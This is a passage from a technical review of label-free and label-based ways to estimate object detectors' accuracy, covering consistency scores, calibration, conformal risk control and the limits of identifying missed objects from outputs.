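An observer who can submit images can use the boxes' positions instead. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, make nine copies of an image with slightly different brightness, contrast, blur, noise or colour. The objects don't move, so a good detector should draw nearly the same boxes on every copy. For each pair of copies i and j, a program matches the boxes one to one, ignores overlaps with an IoU of 0.5 or less, and averages the IoU of the matched boxes to get γᵢⱼ. The Cumulative Consensus Score (CCS) is the average over all pairs of the M copies:

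CCS = Σ γᵢⱼ / (M(M − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

In their example with three copies, the detector finds two objects in each of the first two copies. The matched boxes have IoUs of 0.5625 and 0.6, so γ₁₂ is 0.58. In the third copy it finds only one object, whose box has an IoU of 0.59 with its match in the second copy and 0.47 with its match in the first. So γ₂₃ is 0.59, γ₁₃ is zero, and the CCS is 0.39. The object missed in the third copy doesn't lower γ₂₃, because the average covers only matched boxes.

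CCS is also unreliable on empty scenes. If a detector returns no boxes for any copy, its score is zero, even if the road is empty. A detector that hallucinates the same car in all nine copies would score close to 1.

Manoharan and colleagues used CCS to choose the better of two detectors for each image, not to estimate mAP. They compared a Faster R-CNN with a RetinaNet on 1,000 KITTI images, using F1 scores calculated from labels as the reference. CCS and F1 agreed on the better detector 95% of the time, but this figure covers only 130 images. The researchers excluded the other 870 because the two detectors' F1 scores or CCS values were too close. With a looser CCS threshold, which kept about two-thirds of the images where the F1 scores clearly differed, agreement fell to 75%. They also used labels to set these thresholds.

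For three other pairs of detectors, CCS's agreement with F1 was 91%, 89% and 73%. The lowest figure came from comparing a Faster R-CNN after one round of training with one after 50 rounds. Simpler signals did little better than chance on the original pair, with average confidence choosing the same detector as F1 in 55% of the cases kept. CCS therefore provides some information about which detector is better. It needs only the final boxes, but the detector must run nine times per image, which took about a quarter of a second on a data-centre graphics processor.

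### Candidate boxes: PCR

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, ICCV 2025) uses the candidate boxes that NMS would discard. Its method, PCR, calculates two scores. It needs these boxes and their confidence scores, but only one run of the detector per image.

The consistency score compares each final box with the candidates that overlap it. For final box i, draw the smallest box that encloses all those candidates, called the merged box. The consistency of box i is

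sᵢ = (IoU + closeness) / 2

where the IoU is between the final box and the merged box, and closeness is one minus the distance between their centres, divided by half the final box's diagonal. If the final box is 100 pixels square and the merged box extends 20 pixels further to the right, the IoU is 0.83, the closeness is 0.86 and sᵢ is 0.85.

The score for an image with N final boxes is

S_C = (1/N) Σ sᵢ × σ_C(hᵢ), with σ_C(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(60(h − 0.5)))

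where hᵢ is the confidence of box i. The weight σ_C is 0.998 for a confidence of 0.4 and 0.002 for a confidence of 0.6, so only boxes below about 0.5 count. A high S_C goes with a low mAP. Yoo and colleagues explain that when many weak candidates cluster around a weak final box, the detector is probably returning repeatedly to a place with no object.

The reliability score measures what share of the candidates surround confident final boxes:

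S_R = Σ σ_R(h) over candidates around final boxes with confidence above 0.5 / Σ σ_R(h) over all candidates

σ_R(h) = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^(−10(h − 0.5)))

Here h is the candidate's confidence, and a very confident candidate counts almost five times as much as a very weak one. If ten candidates with confidence 0.9 surround a confident final box and ten with confidence 0.2 surround a weak one, S_R is 9.86 / (9.86 + 2.38), or 0.81. A high S_R goes with a high mAP.

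PCR averages both scores over all the images in a dataset and estimates

mAP = w₀ + w₁S_C + w₂S_R

where the regression on labelled sets supplies the three weights. A detector that skips NMS, such as YOLO26 in its default mode, may not produce the clusters of candidates that PCR relies on.

### Disturbing the network: box stability

Yang and colleagues' own score, box stability, requires access to the network's internals. They run the detector normally, then again with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. They match the boxes from the two runs and average the overlap between matched boxes, using a variant of IoU. If the boxes barely move, the detector is probably accurate on that kind of image. As with CCS, boxes without a match don't affect the average, so an object that disappears under dropout doesn't lower the score.

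In tests with a RetinaNet, box stability estimated mAP for vehicles with an average error of 2.25 points, compared with 4.46 for the next best score, average thresholded confidence. For pedestrians, its error was 3.29 points, only slightly lower than the 3.42 points for a score based on the entropy (spread) of the class probabilities.

Yang and colleagues report that box stability is only weakly related to accuracy on single images, and recommend using at least 50 images. They also warn that the measure may fail when the mAP is as low as 1 or 2, because a detector that misses nearly everything produces too few boxes to compare.

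### How accurate are the estimates?

Yoo and colleagues compared PCR with box stability and four confidence-based scores, using four detectors. They fitted each line twice, once on sets altered like Yang and colleagues' and once on sets with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and snow. In both cases, they tested it on unaltered photographs from a source they had left out. The average errors, in mAP points, were:

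| Score | Vehicles, line fitted on altered images | Vehicles, line fitted on corrupted images | Vehicles, overall | Pedestrians, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of high-confidence boxes | 5.87 | 9.61 | 7.74 | 7.44 |
| Entropy | 6.07 | 11.16 | 8.62 | 7.53 |
| Average confidence | 7.58 | 10.97 | 9.27 | 6.03 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 7.12 | 11.22 | 9.17 | 6.62 |
| Box stability | 4.93 | 8.96 | 6.94 | 6.22 |
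| PCR | 4.39 | 5.66 | 5.03 | 3.60 |

PCR did best overall on both tasks. Box stability did worse than in the original paper, partly because Yoo and colleagues could not fully reproduce it. They found that the published code differed from the settings the paper described.

But PCR's error of 5.03 points on vehicles is only slightly lower than that of a guess that ignores the new images. Guessing the average mAP of the other nine vehicle datasets would have been wrong by 5.2 points on average across the four detectors, using no more labels than the regression does. Every other score in the table has a larger overall error on vehicles than this guess. The guess does well because the ten datasets were about equally difficult. RetinaNet's true mAP on them ranged only from 26.2 to 42.4, according to the extended version of the PCR paper. PCR's advantage is clearer for pedestrians. With the true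 mAPs that Yang and colleagues report for their pedestrian detector, the same kind of guess would be wrong by 5.8 points, compared with PCR's 3.60.

The averages also hide some large errors. With the line fitted on corrupted images, PCR's estimate for RetinaNet was off by only 0.4 points on one dataset but by 13.8 on KITTI. Average thresholded confidence was off by 62 points on a set of traffic videos where the true mAP was 39.9, so its estimate must have been about 102 or −22, both outside the possible range for mAP.

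PCR does have one advantage over a guess, which is that its estimate can fall when conditions get worse. To see how difficulty affects the method, Yoo and colleagues fitted separate lines on images with each of five levels of corruption:

| Severity of corruption in the fitting images | PCR error | Box stability error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 4.90 | 7.88 |
| 3 | 6.47 | 12.43 |
| 4 | 9.71 | 17.98 |
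| 5 | 12.32 | 23.30 |

The held-out photographs in their test are uncorrupted, so the last row gives the error when a line learned from badly corrupted images is applied to ordinary ones. A user is more likely to need the opposite, applying a line learned from clear images to images taken in fog.

If a detector's true mAP is 20, an error of 12.32 points means an estimate of about 8 or 32. An estimate of 8 would make the detector look almost useless, while 32 would look normal for the detectors in this study, which scored between 25.5 and 44.4 on the vehicle datasets. Even an error of 5 points would give an estimate of 15 or 25, which is too imprecise to show whether a small update had improved the detector. Because mAP combines missed objects and false detections into one score, even a perfect estimate wouldn't show how many pedestrians the detector misses.

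The estimates are especially poor for the hardest images. When the extended version tested the 10% of images in each vehicle dataset on which the detectors did worst, the average error was 13.1 points for PCR and 13.9 for box stability. Using a separate line for sets with an mAP below 5 reduced PCR's error to 5.6 points, but a user would have to know that the mAP was very low before choosing that line. For detectors with several classes, PCR's average error was 7.75 points, about the same as box stability's 7.96.

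### Radar and changing seas

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct one major weakness of confidence-based estimates. The detector in the study divides the radar's range into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing clutter or a target. In rough seas, it can give wrong answers with high confidence.

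Suppose half the cells contain targets, as in the labelled data, but the detector calls every cell clutter with 99% confidence. Average confidence implies an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 50%. Zang and colleagues' method, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), assigns a label to each output, keeping the proportions of targets and clutter found in the labelled data and making the total gap between outputs and labels as small as possible. The average gap is the estimated error rate. Here half the outputs have to be labelled "target", with a gap of 0.99 each, and the rest have a gap of 0.01. The average is 0.5, which matches the true error rate.

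A variant called TPOT uses the share of costs above a threshold instead of their average. It sets the threshold so that, on labelled validation data, this share matches the detector's known error rate.

They tested both methods on 71 hourly recordings of the sea off Yantai in China, made over three days in 2022. Each of eight detectors learned from one recording, and the methods then estimated its error rate on the other 70. These are the average errors in percentage points, giving equal weight to conditions with low and high error rates:

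| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.17 | 38.28 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.09 | 31.82 |
| POT | 3.76 | 9.51 |
| TPOT | 2.17 | 6.20 |

The improvement is large, and the changes in the sea were real, although one of the four target types was simulated. However, POT assumes that the proportion of targets stays about the same. In the car-park model, this means assuming that the share of full bays is known, which removes one of the three unknowns. If the targets left and the detector correctly reported only clutter, POT would still estimate an error rate of 50%. The assumption would be hard to defend for a car's camera, which might see dozens of pedestrians outside a school and none on a motorway. POT also needs class probabilities for every cell, including empty ones, whereas most object detectors return scores only for the boxes they report.

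### Do artificial corruptions stand in for real conditions?

Real fog and snow are expensive to photograph and label, so researchers often add them to clear images with software. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this substitute on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They measured how well each model did on artificially corrupted street scenes and on real ones photographed in bad weather or at night:

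| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are, overall, a reliable substitute for real ones. Using them is reasonable for comparing models' general robustness, but not for testing how a model handles fog or darkness. Even a high correlation between results on artificial and real corruptions shows only that models rank similarly on both. Every model could still lose twice as much accuracy in real snow as in artificial snow, and an mAP estimate based on artificial snow would then be too high.

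Yoo and colleagues chose corruptions because they considered them more realistic than Yang and colleagues' alterations. Yet all six scores predicted vehicle mAP on real photographs less accurately when the line was fitted to corrupted images. This may be partly because some corrupted sets have an mAP near zero, where the relation between the scores and mAP changes. Leaving out sets with an mAP below 5 reduced PCR's error from 5.7 to 5.2 points.

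Guillory and colleagues set a good standard for such tests by fitting their predictor on artificial shifts and testing it on natural ones. They point out that a predictor has an unfair advantage if it was fitted on a shift similar to the one in the test. Yoo and colleagues' tests on held-out photographs meet this standard. The results support the claim that PCR can estimate accuracy on another ordinary dataset to within about 5 points on average, but they don't show that it would detect a collapse in accuracy in real fog.

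Access to a detector's internal features does not remove the problem. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, trained a monitor that uses these features to predict the detector's precision and recall at every confidence threshold from a single image. On artificially degraded COCO photographs, the monitor's precision–recall curves had an average error of 0.054, compared with 0.128 for always predicting the average curve. The practical gains were small when they trained and tested monitors on natural variations in scene and time of day. They acknowledge that artificial degradations can't represent every change a detector will meet in use. To check that any of these methods works in real fog, an engineer would need labelled photographs of real fog, and could use the same photographs to measure the detector's mAP directly.

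## What do confidence scores show, and what can a labelled sample guarantee?

Estimators such as PCR use confidence scores to predict accuracy across a whole dataset. A person looking at one box can read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the box is correct, but only if the detector is calibrated. This means that of 100 boxes with a score of 0.8, about 80 are correct.

Calibrated scores let an observer estimate the number of false positives without any labels. The four boxes in the street scene had scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to 2.8. If the detector is calibrated, frames with these scores contain an average of 2.8 correct boxes and 1.2 false positives. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) uses the same sum to estimate the false positives in each camera frame. But the missed car behind the hedge has no score, so it adds nothing to the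 sum.

### How well calibrated are detectors?

To check calibration, an evaluator sorts boxes from labelled images into bins by score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |share correct in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a detector's boxes are grouped by score into two bins. The first bin has 100 boxes with an average score of 0.8, and 60 are correct. The second has 300 boxes with an average score of 0.3, and 90 are correct. The share correct in each bin is its precision, which is 0.6 in the first bin and 0.3 in the second. Average score and precision therefore differ by 0.2 in the first bin and match in the second. The first bin holds a quarter of the boxes, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05.

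Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. They then tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. These are the results for three of the detectors:

| Detector | ECE, clear day | ECE, night | Recall for people, clear day | Recall for people, night |
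|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 54% | 32% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

DETR's confidence scores were far from its accuracy by day and further from it at night. YOLOv8m's calibration error fell slightly at night, but the model missed 68% of people, up from 46% by day. Its recall for buses fell from 55% to 12%, although the night images contained only 57 buses. Differences between the two datasets other than darkness may explain some of these changes.

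A low ECE can also hide poor calibration among the boxes that matter. Suppose a detector returns 10 boxes with a score of 0.8, half of them correct, and 990 boxes with a score of 0.01, about 1% of them correct. The ECE is only 0.003, because nearly all the boxes have low, well-calibrated scores. The ECE therefore depends on the lowest score the evaluator includes. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) deals with this by averaging its measurements over 12 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.60.

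Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* that trained detectors' uncertainty estimates are typically unreliable. The preprint, *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), found that the final filtering of a detector's outputs also affects calibration. Faster R-CNN's class scores were too low before this filtering and too high after it.

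An engineer with labelled images can correct the scores. One common method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the success rate of detections with similar scores in the labelled data, while never giving a higher score a lower probability. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) compared it with Cal-DETR, a detector trained to be well calibrated. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), isotonic regression's calibration error on COCO was more than 7 percentage points lower. Kuzucu and colleagues also criticised the usual way of measuring calibration for neglecting missed objects.

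The correction may stop working when conditions change. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in new environments, warns that scores there can become too high or too low, by amounts that vary with class and object size. Correcting them again is difficult without labels from the new environment. Even a perfect correction changes only the scores of existing boxes. If a detector reports only the 100 easiest of 1,000 cars, each with a score of 1, it is perfectly calibrated but misses 90% of the cars.

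### Checking boxes and searching images

The same distinction determines what a person can learn by checking a detector's work. If someone checks 200 randomly chosen boxes and finds 180 correct, the detector's precision is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. This check is quick because the boxes show the person where to look.

The check leaves recall unknown. Suppose the detector returned 10,000 boxes, of which about 9,000 are correct. If the images contain 10,000 objects, its recall is about 90%. If they contain 18,000, its recall is about 50%. The sample of boxes would look the same in both cases, and even checking all 10,000 boxes would not distinguish them.

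To estimate recall, annotators have to choose images at random and search each one completely, preferably without seeing the detector's boxes. If they find 2,000 objects in 500 images and the detector missed 300 of them, its miss rate is about 15%. This estimate is less certain than one from 2,000 unrelated objects, because darkness or fog can make a detector miss many objects in the same image. Rare objects require searching many more images. If one image in 1,000 contains a wheelchair user, annotators would have to search about 100,000 images to find 100 that do.

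Contradictions between outputs can make the search more efficient, provided annotators also search images without any. Suppose a monitor flags contradictions in 1,000 of 10,000 images. Annotators search 100 flagged images and find 80 misses, then search 100 unflagged images and find 5. The estimated total is 1,000 × 0.8 + 9,000 × 0.05, or 1,250 misses. More than a third of these are in unflagged images, so annotators who searched only flagged images would not have known about them.

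Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators also overlook objects, even after several rounds of labelling. If the 500 images contained another 100 objects that neither the annotators nor the detector found, the true miss rate would be 400 out of 2,100, or 19%.

### Learning which reported boxes are wrong

With enough checked boxes, a program can learn to recognise a detector's false positives. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) describes each box with 46 statistics plus the probability of each class. The statistics include the box's score, position and size, the number of overlapping candidates that NMS discarded, and the spread of those candidates' scores and positions. Gradient boosting, a standard learning method, is trained on labelled boxes to predict whether a new box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object.

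The results below use AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct box ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Dataset | Lowest score included | AUROC, score alone | AUROC, MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | COCO | 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.898 |
| YOLOv3 | Pascal VOC | 0.5 | 0.877 | 0.931 |
| YOLOv3 | KITTI | 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.964 |
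| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.5 | 0.848 | 0.861 |
| Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 10⁻¹² | 0.998 | 0.999 |

MetaDetect always beat the score alone, but the average gain across the tests was only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The paper's highest AUROC, 0.999, came from a test that included boxes with scores as low as one in a trillion. In that test, the score alone already separated the boxes almost perfectly. The YOLOv3 results with a threshold of 0.5 are better evidence that the extra statistics help, because a user might act on the boxes that pass that threshold.

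MetaDetect needs the candidate boxes from before NMS, but it seems to gain little from deeper access. Schubert and colleagues added 20 statistics from running YOLOv3 with dropout, which did not consistently improve the results. Like Penquitt and colleagues, they found real objects in some boxes counted as false under KITTI's labels, and MetaDetect had rated these boxes highly.

MetaDetect was trained and tested on boxes from the same dataset, so these results don't show how it would perform in new conditions. Taylor and colleagues trained a similar model on 3.34 million boxes from BDD100K, also using some of the network's internal features. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated on other BDD100K images. But on photographs of real fog from the DAWN dataset, 17% of the boxes it gave a probability of about 9% were correct.

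### Learning which objects a detector will miss

A detector outputs no box for an object it misses, so a program that predicts misses has to use the image itself. Yang and colleagues at Tongji University (not the team that developed box stability) present such a program in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2021). They ran SSD on KITTI's labelled street scenes and recorded every car it missed, a total of 13,265 in 5,184 images. They then trained a second neural network to draw boxes around the cars in an image that SSD would miss.

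The second network doesn't use SSD's weights or activations, so SSD can be a black box. The researchers let the second network learn its own visual features because the usual explanations, such as an object being small or partly hidden, left more than 28% of misses unexplained for two detectors they examined.

On test images from KITTI, the network found 88% of the cars that SSD had missed, and 82% of its predictions were correct. Unlike a search for contradictions, the network can find a car that the detector misses in every frame. But every image in the main test set contained at least one missed car. In ordinary use, some images contain none, and any prediction on those is a false alarm, so the share of correct predictions would probably be lower than 82%.

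It is also unclear how much the second network learned about SSD in particular. SSD had trained on Pascal VOC's everyday photographs and did poorly on KITTI, while the second network trained on KITTI itself. An ordinary car detector trained on the same images might have found many of the same cars, but the researchers did not test this. Adding the predicted misses to SSD's output raised its average precision by more than 50% on KITTI, but the benefit was smaller in unfamiliar scenes, where its F1 score rose by only 8.2% on nuScenes and 4.8% on images from a video game.

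### Conformal risk control

The learned predictors come with no promise about how many errors they will leave. Conformal risk control does offer a guarantee, though a narrow one. It uses labelled images to choose a setting, such as the score threshold, that keeps the expected error below a chosen limit. It works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled images on which the detector has not trained. These are the calibration set.
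2. Choose a loss between 0 and 1 for each image that can only fall as the threshold falls. The share of an image's objects that the detector misses is one example.
3. Choose a limit α for the expected loss, such as 0.2.
4. For each threshold τ, calculate the average loss R(τ) over the calibration set. Use the highest threshold for which

(n × R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose there are 99 calibration images and α is 0.2. At a threshold of 0.3, the average loss is 0.21 and the formula gives 0.218, which is above α. At a threshold of 0.2, the average loss is 0.19 and the formula gives 0.198, so this threshold is acceptable.

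The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. The method assumes that this image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the 100 images was equally likely. The new image is then no more likely to be hard than any other, so its expected loss is at most the average over all 100, which the formula keeps below α. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the detector works or how good it is.

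The guarantee covers the average over many possible calibration sets and new images. If half the images are taken at night, a detector that misses nothing by day and 40% of the objects at night still meets a limit of 20%. The loss also gives each image equal weight, so missing the only pedestrian on an empty road counts as much as missing all 20 in a crowd.

Taylor and colleagues tested what happens when weather breaks the assumption, using YOLOv8x with a miss limit of 20%. On DAWN, a single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, but at night the lower thresholds produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which is too many for a car to realistically brake for.

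Lowering the threshold can't recover an object that has no candidate box. In the same tests, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even with a minimum score of 0.001. These objects count as misses at every threshold, so the method finds no valid setting for a 10% limit on misses. If the limit is 20% and 15% of objects never get a box, only another 5% can be missed because of the threshold. The guarantee doesn't show where any of the missed objects are.

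The number of false positives also depends on which objects the labels include. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) applied the method to a detector that looks for lung nodules in CT scans, with a target of finding at least 90% of them. At that target, the detector produced about 2 false positives per scan when the labels contained only nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, and 118 per scan with the labels on which the radiologists agreed least.

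### Guarantees for boxes and classes

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the position and class of each object. Its procedure, SeqCRC, first sets the score threshold. It then sets a margin to add around every box, so that the boxes cover the objects, and determines how many class labels to attach to each box, so that the correct one is among them. Because these later settings depend on the threshold and use the same calibration images, SeqCRC calculates two thresholds. It uses the formula with the added 1 to calculate the threshold for new images, and the formula without the 1 to calculate a slightly higher threshold for setting the margin and labels.

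They calibrated SeqCRC on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500. The limits were 2% for the first step and 5% each for position and class, which gives a combined limit of 10% for position and class. The measured combined error was usually between 8% and 10%, as the theory predicts. How useful the output was depended on the rule for matching real objects to boxes. For DETR, the best results with three rules were:

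| What the matching rule compares | Boxes per image | Size of boxes compared with the originals | Class labels per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Both | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |

The size is the square root of the ratio of areas, so 1.40 means the sides are about 40% longer. The guarantee holds in every row, but a box with 44 of COCO's 80 labels is of little use. Even the compromise in the last row attaches nearly nine labels to each box.

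The first step's losses only compare the number of boxes with the number of objects, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector finds 98% of objects. If an image contains four cars and the detector returns three correct boxes and one hallucination, the loss is zero. The position step checks where the boxes are, but it can match several objects to the same box. A missed child could therefore count as covered if the margin around a nearby adult's box is wide enough. If an image contains objects but no boxes remain after the threshold, SeqCRC assigns the maximum loss of 1. Taylor and colleagues' loss is stricter because each object needs its own matching box.

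SeqCRC doesn't limit false positives. Andéol and colleagues explain that the method needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold falls, but precision can go up or down.

When Taylor and colleagues repeated the experiment with YOLOv8x, they got nearly the same number of boxes per image (11.5 compared with 11.7) but much smaller margins. In one configuration, the boxes grew by a factor of 1.30 instead of 3.87. The likely cause is an error in the original code that misplaces boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. The guarantee had still held because calibration widened the margins enough to make up for the misplaced boxes, so a valid guarantee is not evidence that the detector is working properly.

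Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, studied margins in more detail on three driving datasets. They allowed a 10% chance of error for each of a box's four coordinates, which guarantees that at least 60% of the adjusted boxes are right on all four. With the same margin for every box, 72% to 75% were right on all four. With margins that grew with the detector's own estimate of its uncertainty, 69% to 72% were, and the boxes fitted more tightly, raising the average IoU with the true boxes on KITTI from 0.75 to 0.80. The variable margins require a detector trained to estimate its uncertainty, whereas fixed margins work with any detector's final boxes.

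One of the three datasets, CODA, tests a detector in unfamiliar scenes, since the detector was trained on BDD100K. But Ries and colleagues calibrated the margins on 80% of CODA's boxes and tested them on the other 20%. The coverage of about 70% on CODA therefore shows that fresh labels can restore the guarantee in a new environment, but not how well margins calibrated elsewhere would work there.

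Their coverage figures also apply only to objects for which the detector returned a box. If a detector finds half the cars in a scene and the adjusted boxes cover 75% of those, they cover only 37.5% of all the cars.

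## Which failures cannot be inferred from outputs?

An object that never gets a box doesn't appear in a detector's outputs. More generally, two situations with different error rates can produce exactly the same outputs. Statisticians call such situations observationally equivalent. No method that uses only the outputs can distinguish them, even with a larger dataset.

### Hidden objects that look like empty places

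Suppose that 40% of the bays in the car park hold ordinary cars, which the detector finds with probability 0.8 per look. Another 10% hold cars under grey covers, which it finds with probability 0.1. The other 50% are empty, and the detector hallucinates a car in each of them with probability 0.1 per look. The chance of k detections in T looks at a bay is

P(k) = C(T, k) × [0.4 × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2ᵀ⁻ᵏ + 0.1 × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ᵀ⁻ᵏ + 0.5 × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ᵀ⁻ᵏ]

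The terms for covered cars and empty bays differ only in their weights, so they add up to 0.6 × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ᵀ⁻ᵏ. The whole formula is then the same as for a car park where 40% of the bays hold cars and 60% are empty. From these outputs, the three-look solution would give a miss rate of 20%. The true rate is (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.5, or 34%.

More looks don't help, because the two formulas are equal for every T. After a thousand looks at each bay, an observer could sort the bays almost perfectly into those with a detection rate of 0.8 and those with a rate of 0.1. The observer still wouldn't know how many of the bays with the low rate hold cars. All of these car parks produce the same outputs:

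| Bays with a covered car | Bays with any car | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 34% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 62% |

Persistent hallucinations cause the same problem in reverse. Suppose there are no covered cars, but a quarter of the bays with the high detection rate hold a skip that the detector usually mistakes for a car. The observer would conclude that 84% of detections are correct, when only 63% are.

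The example doesn't depend on covered cars and empty bays having exactly the same detection rate. If the detector found covered cars 15% of the time, enough looks would reveal a third group of bays. But those bays could contain covered cars, or they could be empty and have a shadow that causes extra hallucinations, and the outputs would not show which.

### When more looks do help

If a detector never hallucinates, every object it reports is real, and the only question is how many it has never reported. Repeated looks are more useful here. Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, compare two imaginary landscapes. In one, a bird species lives at 50% of sites, and observers detect it on 80% of visits to those sites. In the other, it lives at 80% of sites, but it is almost always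 detectable at some and almost never at others. After two visits per site, the expected results are nearly the same:

| Detections in two visits | Species at 50% of sites | Species at 80% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 51% |
| One | 16% | 18% |
| Two | 32% | 31% |

A model that assumes a constant detection rate estimates that the species lives at 50% of sites in one landscape and 52% in the other. After ten visits, the two sets of results clearly differ, but the model still estimates only 64% for the landscape where the true figure is 80%, because more data don't correct its false assumption. In their simulated surveys, Rhinehart and colleagues needed between 3 and 20 visits per site to notice that detection rates varied.

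Knowing that detection rates vary between objects is not enough to determine how many objects are missing. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, explains that the results of T looks depend only on the first T moments of the distribution of detection rates, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵀ. If these moments of one distribution are all the same multiple of another's, the two distributions predict the same data for the objects that appear at least once, but different numbers of objects that never appear.

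Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, warned that models implying different population sizes can fit the data so similarly that even very large samples can't distinguish between them. In one example, with six looks, the data fit equally well whether detection rates are spread evenly between 0.9% and 76% or the population consists of three groups with rates of 16%, 45% and 69%. For every 100 individuals seen, the even spread implies 22 unseen and the three groups imply 15. None of these individuals is close to invisible, since each has at least a 5% chance of appearing in the six looks. In another example, with five looks, two standard distributions gave almost identical data but implied 83 and 156 unseen individuals.

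Each extra look adds another moment of the distribution, so enough looks would separate any such pair of distributions. The exception is an object with a detection rate of zero, which no number of looks will reveal.

### Objects that every detector misses

A second detector doesn't help with objects that neither detector can find. In the capture–recapture example, detector A found 80 objects, B found 70, and 56 were found by both, giving an estimated total of 100. If the images also contain 20 objects that neither can find, these counts stay the same, but the true total is 120. A's recall is then 80/120, or 67%, instead of the estimated 80%, and the two detectors have jointly missed 26 objects instead of six. A third detector with the same blind spot would miss the 20 objects too. Shared blind spots are common, as Schwaiger and colleagues found when they used one person detector to check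 another.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every capture–recapture estimate depends on an assumption that the data can't test. The data describe individuals who appear on at least one list, and the analyst has to assume how these relate to the individuals on none. With two detectors, the assumption can be written as one number, ξ. This is the odds that A finds an object B missed, divided by the odds that A finds an object B found. In the example, A found 56 of B's objects and missed 14, so those odds are 4. A also found 24 objects that B missed. If both detectors missed u objects, then ξ = (24/u) / 4, and so u = 6/ξ:

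| Assumed ξ | Objects missed by both | Total | A's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 6 | 100 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 106 | 75% |
| 0.23 | 26 | 120 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 60 | 154 | 52% |

Every row fits the counts perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence for any of them.

The choice of assumption can greatly change the estimate. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues analysed four lists of civilian casualties in the 1999 Kosovo war, which together named 4,400 people. When they assumed that the lists made by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch were independent, they estimated 9,691 casualties. Under a standard assumption about how all four lists interact, they estimated 16,941. They prefer the lower figure because the two organisations interviewed refugees separately and in similar places. Justifying the assumption this way requires knowing how the lists were made. If no assumption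 can be justified like this, they recommend publishing no estimate.

If we know why two detectors fail together, we can make a weaker assumption than full independence. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) assumes only that two known lists are independent among people with the same measured characteristics. If one list mainly covers one region and the other list another, they are dependent overall but may be independent within each region. Similarly, two cameras that both miss distant cars may err independently among cars at the same distance. The method handles causes that the observer can measure, such as distance, but not causes that nobody has thought of, such as a grey cover.

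### Modelling dependent errors

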